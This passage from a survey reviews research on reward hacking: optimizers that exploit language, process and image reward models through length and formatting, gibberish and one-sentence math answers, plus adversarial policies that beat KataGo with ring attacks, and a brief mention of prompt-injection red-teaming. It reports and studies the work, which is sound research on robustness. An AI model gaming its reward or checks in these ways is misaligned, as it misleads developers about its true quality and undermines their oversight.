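A pool of 8,192 sampled answers contains only text that the base policy is fairly likely to write. Other optimizers can find less likely text. Researchers have tried three kinds on language reward models: programs that make small edits to an existing answer, ordinary training that raises the proxy reward, and searches designed to find the reward model's errors. Their success rates range from almost zero to 100%, sometimes on the same reward model. The rates differ partly because of what each optimizer can write and partly because of what the researchers reward it for.

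### Length and formatting

Ordinary training mostly finds mundane exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes "feature-level exploitation" as the most common kind. The policy produces more of some surface feature that accompanies high scores, such as length, politeness or heavy formatting, without doing the task any better. The survey's explanation is that a policy can add such features more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

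*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four of these features by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. The preference for length probably starts with the human comparisons. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with more comprehensive ones.

An obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to raise its score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. The policy could write any answer, subject to a KL penalty, and lost a fixed number of points per 100 tokens. At the lower of the two rates they tried, 4 points, an answer that was 50 tokens longer had to score 2 points higher to get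 the same score after the length penalty. They judged true quality by accuracy on factual questions with known answers, and measured how much confidence the policy expressed.

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the base policy's level. One plausible reason for the overconfidence is that qualifications take up tokens, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

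A developer might not notice such a shift in an ordinary test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish three outcomes: a correction that removed the bias, one that moved the policy to a different bias, and one that made the policy's answers worse. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained policy will write other answers. The developer can tell the outcomes apart by examining what an optimized policy writes and measuring several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with this evidence.

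### A policy trained to find errors

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared small edits, ordinary training and purpose-built search on the same reward model. The paper's method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. The first test used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 8 billion, and had the same design as the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

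An attack counted as a success if it produced two answers that the proxy and the gold model ranked in opposite orders. Two nearly identical answers can meet this standard by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter one, which required the proxy to score the answer above the base policy's average for that prompt and the gold model to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the base policy's average. In the table, the first figure is for the prompts used in training and the second is for new prompts.

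| Method | What it could produce | What it optimized | Success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | A base answer with some words replaced | Proxy reward, over dozens of candidates | 9.6%, 18.8% | 0%, 0% |
| Style rewriting | A base answer in another style, such as Biblical prose | Proxy reward, over dozens of candidates | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Mismatched answer | An answer to a different prompt | Nothing | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
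| Overtrained policy | Any text | Proxy reward | 8.3%, 7.6% | 2.9%, 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | Any text | High proxy reward and a low score from a second reward model | 99.3%, 100% | 92.9%, 100% |

Synonym substitution found some reversed rankings, but no clearly bad answers that scored well. Replacing a few words rarely changes either reward much, so most of the reversed rankings were probably between answers whose rewards were already close.

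The overtrained policy is closest to what happens in practice. Bukharin and colleagues trained it for 150 steps, although the gold reward was highest after 50. They found that it often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, and that these answers were not necessarily worse than the base policy's.

Adv-RM started from the same language model and could write the same text, so its far higher success rate must come mainly from its objective. It used a second reward model, trained on the same data in a different order, as a rough check on quality. The attack policy's reward was the proxy reward minus about ten times the second model's score, whenever the proxy reward exceeded the base policy's average.

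Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose both models score an excellent answer 3, while a bad answer gets 1 from the proxy and −3 from the second model. Ordinary training moves toward the excellent answer because the proxy scores it higher. If the attack policy's reward is the proxy's score minus 10 times the second model's score, it gets 3 − 30 = −27 for the excellent answer and 1 + 30 = 31 for the bad one.

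The overtrained policy's low success rate therefore doesn't show that it couldn't learn to exploit the errors, since training didn't push it away from good answers that scored highly. It might have started exploiting the errors later, once better writing no longer raised the proxy reward, but the test stopped at three times the best training length.

The attack's success depended heavily on the details of its objective. With equal weights on the two reward models, the strict success rate on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Without the minimum proxy reward, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy could then do well on the objective with answers that both models scored badly.

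Disagreement between the two models predicted low gold reward only among answers that the search had produced. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.70 for the attack policy's answers, compared with −0.05 for the base policy's. Some developers subtract disagreement from the reward during ordinary training, and this result suggests that doing so may mostly add noise until the policy has moved toward unusual answers.

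### Three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were near the top of a public leaderboard at the time. They had no gold model, so four people compared 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced each answer. The table shows how often they judged the higher-scoring answer to be worse.

| Reward model | Synonym substitution | Overtrained policy | Adv-RM |
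|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The attack still succeeded about four times in five against a model with 340 billion parameters, so size offered little protection. Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others.

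Overtrained policies did worse here than in the synthetic test, with errors in about a fifth of the pairs. Synonym substitution did about as well. People applied only the looser standard, so many of these errors may have been small.

The results depended on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, as judges, counting a preference only if it held when the order of the answers was swapped. For Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 83% according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the bad answers fooled the language-model judges too. But a language model can also overstate an attack's success. For synonym substitution on the Skywork model, the success rate was 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 20% according to people.

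### Retraining on the errors

Because nearly all of Adv-RM's answers were bad, Bukharin and colleagues could use them as training data without human labels. They paired each one with a fairly high-scoring answer from the base policy, marked the base policy's answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

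They also trained ordinary policies on the retrained reward models. In the setting without a gold model, they judged the answers with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter reward model. A policy trained on the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, its best gold reward was only slightly higher than without retraining, so retraining mainly delayed the decline. This gives developers who can't see the true reward much more room for error in deciding when to stop, though it would help little if they already knew.

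The benefit to ordinary training is a little surprising, because the overtrained policy had found few of the errors that Adv-RM found. Perhaps the added pairs lowered the scores of unusual answers in general. The reward model's accuracy on standard comparisons rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The final policy was best with around 1,000 added pairs and got worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. Two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on one type of processor. Because the search relies on disagreement between two reward models, it misses any bad answer that both overrate. If both overrated long answers, for example, Adv-RM would get little reward for writing them.

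*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for bad answers with high scores without needing a second reward model. It starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers. The search chooses among the policy's most probable next tokens, which keeps the text fairly fluent, and favours those that raise the reward model's score. The paper also runs the search in the other direction, steering a well-trained policy toward good answers with low scores. It uses Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the answers are still good or bad as intended.

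The search was clearly better than random edits and edits suggested by a language model at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. Bad answers with high scores are more dangerous because training pushes the policy toward them, whereas a low score on a good answer only makes the policy miss it. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models on both kinds of answer, using variants of only 5% of the original pairs. On average, the new models lost less accuracy when the test answers contained padding, repetition, misspellings or capitalized harmful words.

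### Gibberish and the random-token control

All the policies so far began by writing ordinary language, and reinforcement learning tends to explore text close to what a policy already writes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation by applying a fixed scrambling that turned a language model's responses into meaningless text before the reward model scored them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model only to raise that score, with no KL penalty.

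Zhang and colleagues tested two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, including the one that Lamparth and colleagues used, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The text that the optimizer found consisted of repeated fragments, bits of computer code and words from several languages. It obviously did not answer the questions, so they needed no judge of true quality. For comparison, they also scored answers to the same 100 prompts by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

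| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling | 43.8 | 14.8 |

With the second scrambling, all 800 gibberish texts scored higher on the Llama-based model than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three combinations of scrambling and reward model, between 93% and 98% did. The GPT-5 answers had not been optimized for either reward model, so other good answers could score higher, but GPT-5's are a reasonable standard for a helpful answer.

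The random tokens test a common explanation of reward exploitation, that reward models give unreliable scores to anything unlike their training data. Random tokens are about as unlike normal answers as text can be, yet they scored below zero. On the Llama-based model, none of the 800 random texts beat the GPT-5 answer. If each random text is an independent draw, a true success rate above about 0.4% is unlikely. Being unlike the training data is therefore not enough for a high score. The reward model correctly gives most strange text a low score, and finding the exceptions takes a search.

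A second comparison supports this. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.2 under the second scrambling, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The scrambling was the same after training, and the language model differed only in what it had learned from the scores.

The exploit also depended unexpectedly on length. Zhang and colleagues cut the texts from the first scrambling at various points and scored the beginnings. The average score on the Llama-based model was above 30 for the full 2,048 tokens, but removing the last eighth, which left 1,792 tokens, lowered it to about 7, well below GPT-5's. So the high score does not come from a short fragment that adds a few points each time it appears. A developer who scored only shorter passages would have missed the problem.

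Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against the same Llama-based reward model. Without a length penalty, the policy kept its factual accuracy, so it could not have been writing gibberish. The reward model did give some nonsense high scores, but 600 steps of training from an ordinary language model, with a KL penalty, did not lead the policy to it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of this is due to the KL penalty and how much to the starting point.

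### Reward models that score each step

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Developers use these models mostly for mathematics, where they can also check the final result. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied all three kinds of optimizer to process reward models whose scores run from 0 to 1.

Tiwari and colleagues made their small edits with GPT-4o, which rephrased solutions, lengthened or shortened them, or reordered clauses within a step. A second check confirmed that the mathematics had not changed. This test is weaker than a norm-bounded attack because it did not search for the most harmful edit. The purpose-built search used the reward model's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to add to solutions with faulty reasoning. Finally, they used ordinary training to teach a language model with 1.5 billion parameters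 to solve problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the process reward as its only reward. The model could write any solution, and they judged it by whether the final answer was correct.

| Reward model | Average effect of small edits | Score of faulty solutions before and after adding 100 tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Not tested | 0.31 → 0.92 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
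| Skywork, 7 billion | −0.02 to −0.04 | 0.32 → 0.38 | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.01 to −0.03 | 0.29 → 0.25 | Reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The middle figures come from new problems that the search had not seen, but there were only eight solutions, so small differences mean little.

The three tests of the Qwen model seemed to contradict each other. Small edits hardly affected its scores, and the gradient search failed, but ordinary training reached a perfect reward within 100 steps. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step.

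The way Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores probably explains both results. Qwen's model is meant to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The added tokens might have raised one step's score, but the faulty step's low score still determined the total. A solution that makes no mathematical claim has no faulty step to lower its score. The gradient search could not find this exploit, which required leaving the solution out, because it could only add tokens to an existing solution.

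The Skywork policy kept writing long solutions, nearly all of them wrong. To measure how much of its higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the base policy scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy 0.641, but the trained policy's solutions scored only 0.472 after rephrasing. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing but can hardly reflect better mathematics, given how few answers were correct.

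The same type of edit had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02. This suggests that a reward model that is insensitive to style in typical answers can still be quite sensitive to it in answers that a policy has optimized. The evidence is imperfect because Tiwari and colleagues tested ordinary solutions on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model but trained the policy on the smaller one.

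They also made edits that should have lowered the score. Inserting a false assumption reduced a solution's score by an average of 0.78 on the Qwen model but only 0.15 on the Skywork model. Removing the question reduced it by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. A small language model that can solve almost no AIME problems has few legitimate ways to raise its reward, so a stronger policy might have exploited these reward models less.

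### Image scorers

Reward models that score images allow a more direct comparison between small perturbations and unrestricted generation than language reward models do, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and words cannot. Two of the most common image scorers are HPSv2 and PickScore. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes both as versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of generated images.

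CLIP is easy to fool within a small norm ball. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 to raise the scores of bad images and lower those of good ones. Pure noise then outscored the output of a leading image editor. Unoptimized edits have a much smaller and less consistent effect. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested four kinds, including blurring and hue changes. Blurring raised PickScore, while the other three lowered it. None of the four caused a statistically clear drop in HPSv2 scores.

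Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured small perturbations and free generation on the same scorer. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to raise its HPSv2 score. The generator could produce any image, and training followed the scorer's gradients through the pixels. Along the way they measured how far a small change could lower the score, which they call sharpness:

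$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \hat r(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Kim and Sim used two other scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, to measure true quality. As sharpness rose, the images scored worse on both, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Kim and Sim conclude that the generator was exploiting directions in which tiny pixel changes raise the score a lot. When they instead trained it on an estimate of the lowest score near each image, the images scored better with the other scorers as well.

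This is the best evidence here that a norm-bounded test can detect reward exploitation, but it has limits. Sharpness and quality might both have changed as training went on, without one causing the other. PickScore and HPSv2 also derive from a common model, so PickScore may miss some of the same faults. And a generator that follows gradients through the pixels has much in common with a norm-bounded attacker. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes a similar case, in which using gradients to raise the PickScore of individual images added unnatural noise to their fine texture within 30 steps.

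Training that receives only scores seems to find different faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the generator Janus-Pro on an HPS score. Janus-Pro could produce any image, and they judged the results by eye and with seven other measures. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well. The images also had obvious faults, well beyond small perturbations, including oversaturated colours, bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head.

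Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had visible defects of this kind. HPS gave the intact image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. So HPS neither rewards nor penalizes distorted limbs, and training can produce them while raising the score through brighter colours. On a separate benchmark, the generator trained on HPS still beat the original on realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt.

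The habits depend on the scorer. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), generators that fill in missing parts of images became too bright and too detailed under HPSv2, while PickScore favoured dim lighting, muted colours and few details. Averaging the preferences of several scorers gave results in between. Under another learned reward, in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator began adding people who were not in the prompt and drifted toward an anime style. These habits are the visual counterparts of long answers and bold text. A person might like any one of the images without noticing the pattern.

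Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that people found images from a generator trained on PickScore more attractive but lower in quality than those from the original generator. Mao and colleagues then trained a generator with a scorer that they updated during training. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than a set of good reference images, they retrained the scorer to tell the two sets apart. In a human comparison, the resulting generator won 70% of the time against one trained on the fixed scorer, although they found that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality somewhat.

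## Trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In most experiments on reward models, someone has to decide whether a high-scoring output is bad, and judges disagree. The board game Go avoids this problem because its rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. An empty point next to a connected group of stones is called a liberty, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

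The best Go programs play far better than people. They rely on a network that estimates the chance of winning from any position, and this estimate is a learned proxy for the true result. Using only legal moves, an opponent can look for positions that the network misjudges.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Researchers first tried this kind of opponent on weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between two simulated robots. As victims, they used policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, that is, against current or older versions of themselves or their opponents. They kept each victim's parameters fixed and used PPO to train an adversary against it, rewarding the adversary only for winning. The adversary could affect what the victim observed only by moving its own body. It trained for 20 million time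 steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To confirm that the adversary's posture was responsible, Gleave and colleagues fed the runner a fixed, typical value for the blocker's position. An ordinary blocker then won more often (78% of games), as expected against an opponent that cannot see it, but the adversary lost 99% of its games. Unfamiliar behavior alone did not make the runner fall, since blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they scored random tokens with language reward models.

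The rules of the game sometimes limited the adversary. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The adversary also won much less often when both robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joints to confuse the victim with.

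After the runner trained further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training had apparently removed the original confusion but left another weakness.

These victims played worse than people would, so their lack of skill might explain the results. Go programs do not have that excuse.

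### How KataGo chooses a move

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. The program combines them in a tree search:

1. From the current position, follow promising moves until they lead to a position that the search has not yet examined.
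2. Use the network to estimate the chance of winning there and the probabilities of the next moves.
3. Update the average estimate for every move on the path.
4. Repeat many times, then choose a move that the search has favoured.

Each repetition is called a visit. KataGo rivals top professionals without any search, and it is superhuman from roughly 64 visits per move.

KataGo also learns through self-play. Its policy head is trained to imitate the result of the search, and its value head to predict who will win the game. Search can correct a wrong estimate if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. A shallower search only averages estimates that share the same error.

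In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The standard measure of the shortfall is exploitability. Let $u(a,v)$ be the average result of opponent $a$ against program $v$, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let $u^*$ be the result when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $v$ is

$$E(v) = \max_a u(a,v) - u^*.$$

If the players take each colour equally often, $u^*$ is zero. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but every trained opponent gives a lower bound on it. An opponent that wins 97% of its games shows that exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a possible 1. A failed attack doesn't show that exploitability is low, because a better opponent may exist.

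Choosing the program that wins head-to-head can mean choosing the more exploitable one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained two programs with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. The programs differed only in how the value estimate learned from games. The weaker program won 23% of games against the stronger one, but a trained adversary beat the weaker program about 20% of the time and the stronger one about 40%. The adversary's win rate rose to around 90% when it practised first against a version with almost no search and then against versions with progressively more. (Wang and colleagues cite 90% against a program without search and 65% against one with 800 visits.)

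### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues let their adversary query KataGo's network on any position, but not see its parameters. The adversary was trained in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random parameters and at first faced early, weak versions of KataGo.

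The first adversary used only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area does not count as a player's territory if it contains enemy stones, even ones that cannot escape capture. The adversary left a few stones scattered through KataGo's area and kept a small corner for itself. It had trained only against KataGo without search, but the trick also worked against KataGo with very little search. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games when it predicted each reply by simulating KataGo's full search, and 15% when it used only the policy head. A simple patch that restricted passing stopped the trick completely.

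Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary, trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The table shows its results against the unpatched program.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
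|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. More search clearly helps KataGo, although the last two rows include too few games to tell them apart reliably. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and did no better with more.

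KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a typical lost game, and often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, wrote that he believes the network learns to judge a group's safety by something like moving along it in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches each end. A ring has no end, so this method counts the same liberties repeatedly, and a ring with five might look as safe as a group with fifteen. Wu estimates that the shortcut works in more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings. He calls this explanation an oversimplification, but Wang and colleagues did find a few channels in one layer of the network whose output changed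 greatly when a single stone completed the ring. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

### Why the winning play looks weak

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but the adversary loses to ordinary amateurs. They capture its stones and are not fooled by the ring. Wang and colleagues treat this as the sign of a real exploit, because an opponent that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

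Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's ring weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it loses to amateurs. People had much more success with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

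### Defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after more training against a hardened network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go has no obvious counterpart to a norm ball, so they proposed that a robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and that training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of compute. They add, more tentatively, that a robust program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

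Their second defence trained the program and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch by self-play, and with enough search it played at the level of top human players.

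In every case, they then trained new adversaries against the finished program. The 27% figure below comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
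| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, continued from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, explains how the new gift attack works. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo offers it two stones for no good reason. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group that the adversary had seemingly lost comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack took 6% as much compute as training KataGo, though it worked less well against deeper search.

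All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary almost every time with a little search. The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in details such as the size of the group inside the ring, and people find them all about equally easy to counter. The program had learned to defend against particular rings but had not learned the general idea, which an amateur picks up quickly.

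The nine rounds made attacks harder when the program used more search. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the program's training compute, won most games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the undefended KataGo had lost 97% of its games. The adversary that had taken part in all nine rounds did much better, but needed 26% of the program's compute. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the program robust, because defending against any one known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

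The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolution does not cause the vulnerability, although the original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer before the adversary was trained further. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handles ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remains vulnerable. KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). On this evidence, switching to transformers would probably not be enough to fix the vulnerability.

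### Self-play and more varied opponents

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same habits may never exploit a program's mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports a related problem in Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to solve exactly. During self-play, a player sometimes wins from a losing position because its opponent also makes a mistake, and the value network then learns from the wrong result. Something similar presumably happens with rings in Go, since two copies of KataGo that both evaluate a ring as safe will rarely try to capture it.

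One remedy is to train against many different opponents. Czempin and Gleave tried this in two simple games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters, alternating between improving the opponents and improving the protagonist. Then they trained a new adversary against the finished protagonist.

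In Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and shoot beams at each other, an adversary could still beat a protagonist trained against 80 opponents, but it needed almost twice as much training as it did to beat one trained by self-play. This defence also used 81 times as much compute, because every opponent trained for as long as the protagonist.

In the other game, Simple Push, two opponents were enough, and adding more brought no clear benefit. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary for this game until they let the players send each other meaningless messages. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but the adversary learned to use them to confuse its victim. The number of opponents a defence needs, which is unknown for Go, may therefore depend more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on its size.

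Changing self-play itself has had mixed results. *GARIP* (2026) describes training a policy relative to a running average of its past versions. In tests against newly trained opponents, this helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles through strategies. In a board game without this cycling, the ordinary policy was stronger and harder to exploit.

Results for language models look more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker wrote prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model, and the defender became more robust to held-out attacks than models trained against fixed attackers. But the defended Go programs also withstood the attacks they had trained on, then failed against new adversaries trained against the finished programs.

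### What limits the adversary

No norm describes these attacks. Counting the stones that differ between two boards is a poor measure because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Training a program to keep its estimate steady under every one-stone change would therefore teach it errors, just as training it to ignore the word "not" in a text would. A larger radius would teach it more errors and might still not include the ring positions, which can differ from ordinary games by dozens of stones.

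Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with one closer to the norm-bounded kind. That other attack adds two carefully chosen moves to an existing game, which makes KataGo play badly when it uses little search. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The rules still limit the adversary. On each turn, it can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass, and then KataGo moves. It cannot set up a ring directly, so it has to play in a way that makes KataGo build one. But it can make any legal move, however strange, so it resembles the unconstrained attacker described by Gilmer and colleagues. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not protect it, because that strength came from positions that good players reach.

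### Where the comparison with reward exploitation fails

A frozen copy of KataGo resembles a reward model that a developer trains once and then optimizes against. But the adversary learned only from its wins and losses against that copy, and it had little chance of outplaying KataGo at ordinary Go, so it could win almost only by finding KataGo's errors. A policy trained against a reward model can also raise its score by writing better answers. In this respect, the Go adversary is closer to Adv-RM, the policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained to find a reward model's errors, than to their overtrained policy, which mostly wrote decent answers. The Go results show how serious a learned system's hidden errors can be, but not how often ordinary training would find them.

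Wang and colleagues trained their adversary from random parameters, partly because this encourages a search for weaknesses instead of just producing a better Go player, and they did not penalize unusual play. By contrast, a language policy starts from a base policy that writes sensible text, and developers often penalize it for moving away from that base.

The adversary also did not exploit the score it trained on, because it won under the rules of Go and its proxy reward was therefore the same as its true reward. The flawed estimate was KataGo's, and the adversary never received a reward for raising it. KataGo itself optimizes that estimate, since its search favours moves that lead to positions with a high estimated chance of winning. It helps build the ring because its value head rates the ring as safe. This error seldom hurts KataGo in games against itself, and reliably steering it into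 those positions took an opponent trained to win.

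## Whether norm-bounded robustness protects against wider search

Developers can't train a network on every input that a search might reach, but they can make its output change slowly around the inputs they have, in the hope that this also helps further away. Suppose that, from any image, a move of length 3 or less changes a classifier's score by at most 1 point. A search that travels a distance of 40 can be divided into 14 such moves, so it can gain at most 14 points and could not produce a false gain of 100.

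This argument has two gaps. Adversarial training enforces smoothness only around the training images, and the search leaves that region after a few moves. Smoothness also limits deserved score gains as much as undeserved ones, so it slows the search without steering it toward better images. Only experiments can show whether smoothness near the data helps further out.

### Long searches against robust image classifiers

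The best evidence for the hope comes from Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet against attacks within an L2 radius of 3. For images of this size, that is equivalent to changing every number by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. Then they used the finished classifier to make pictures:

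1. Draw a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the chosen class.
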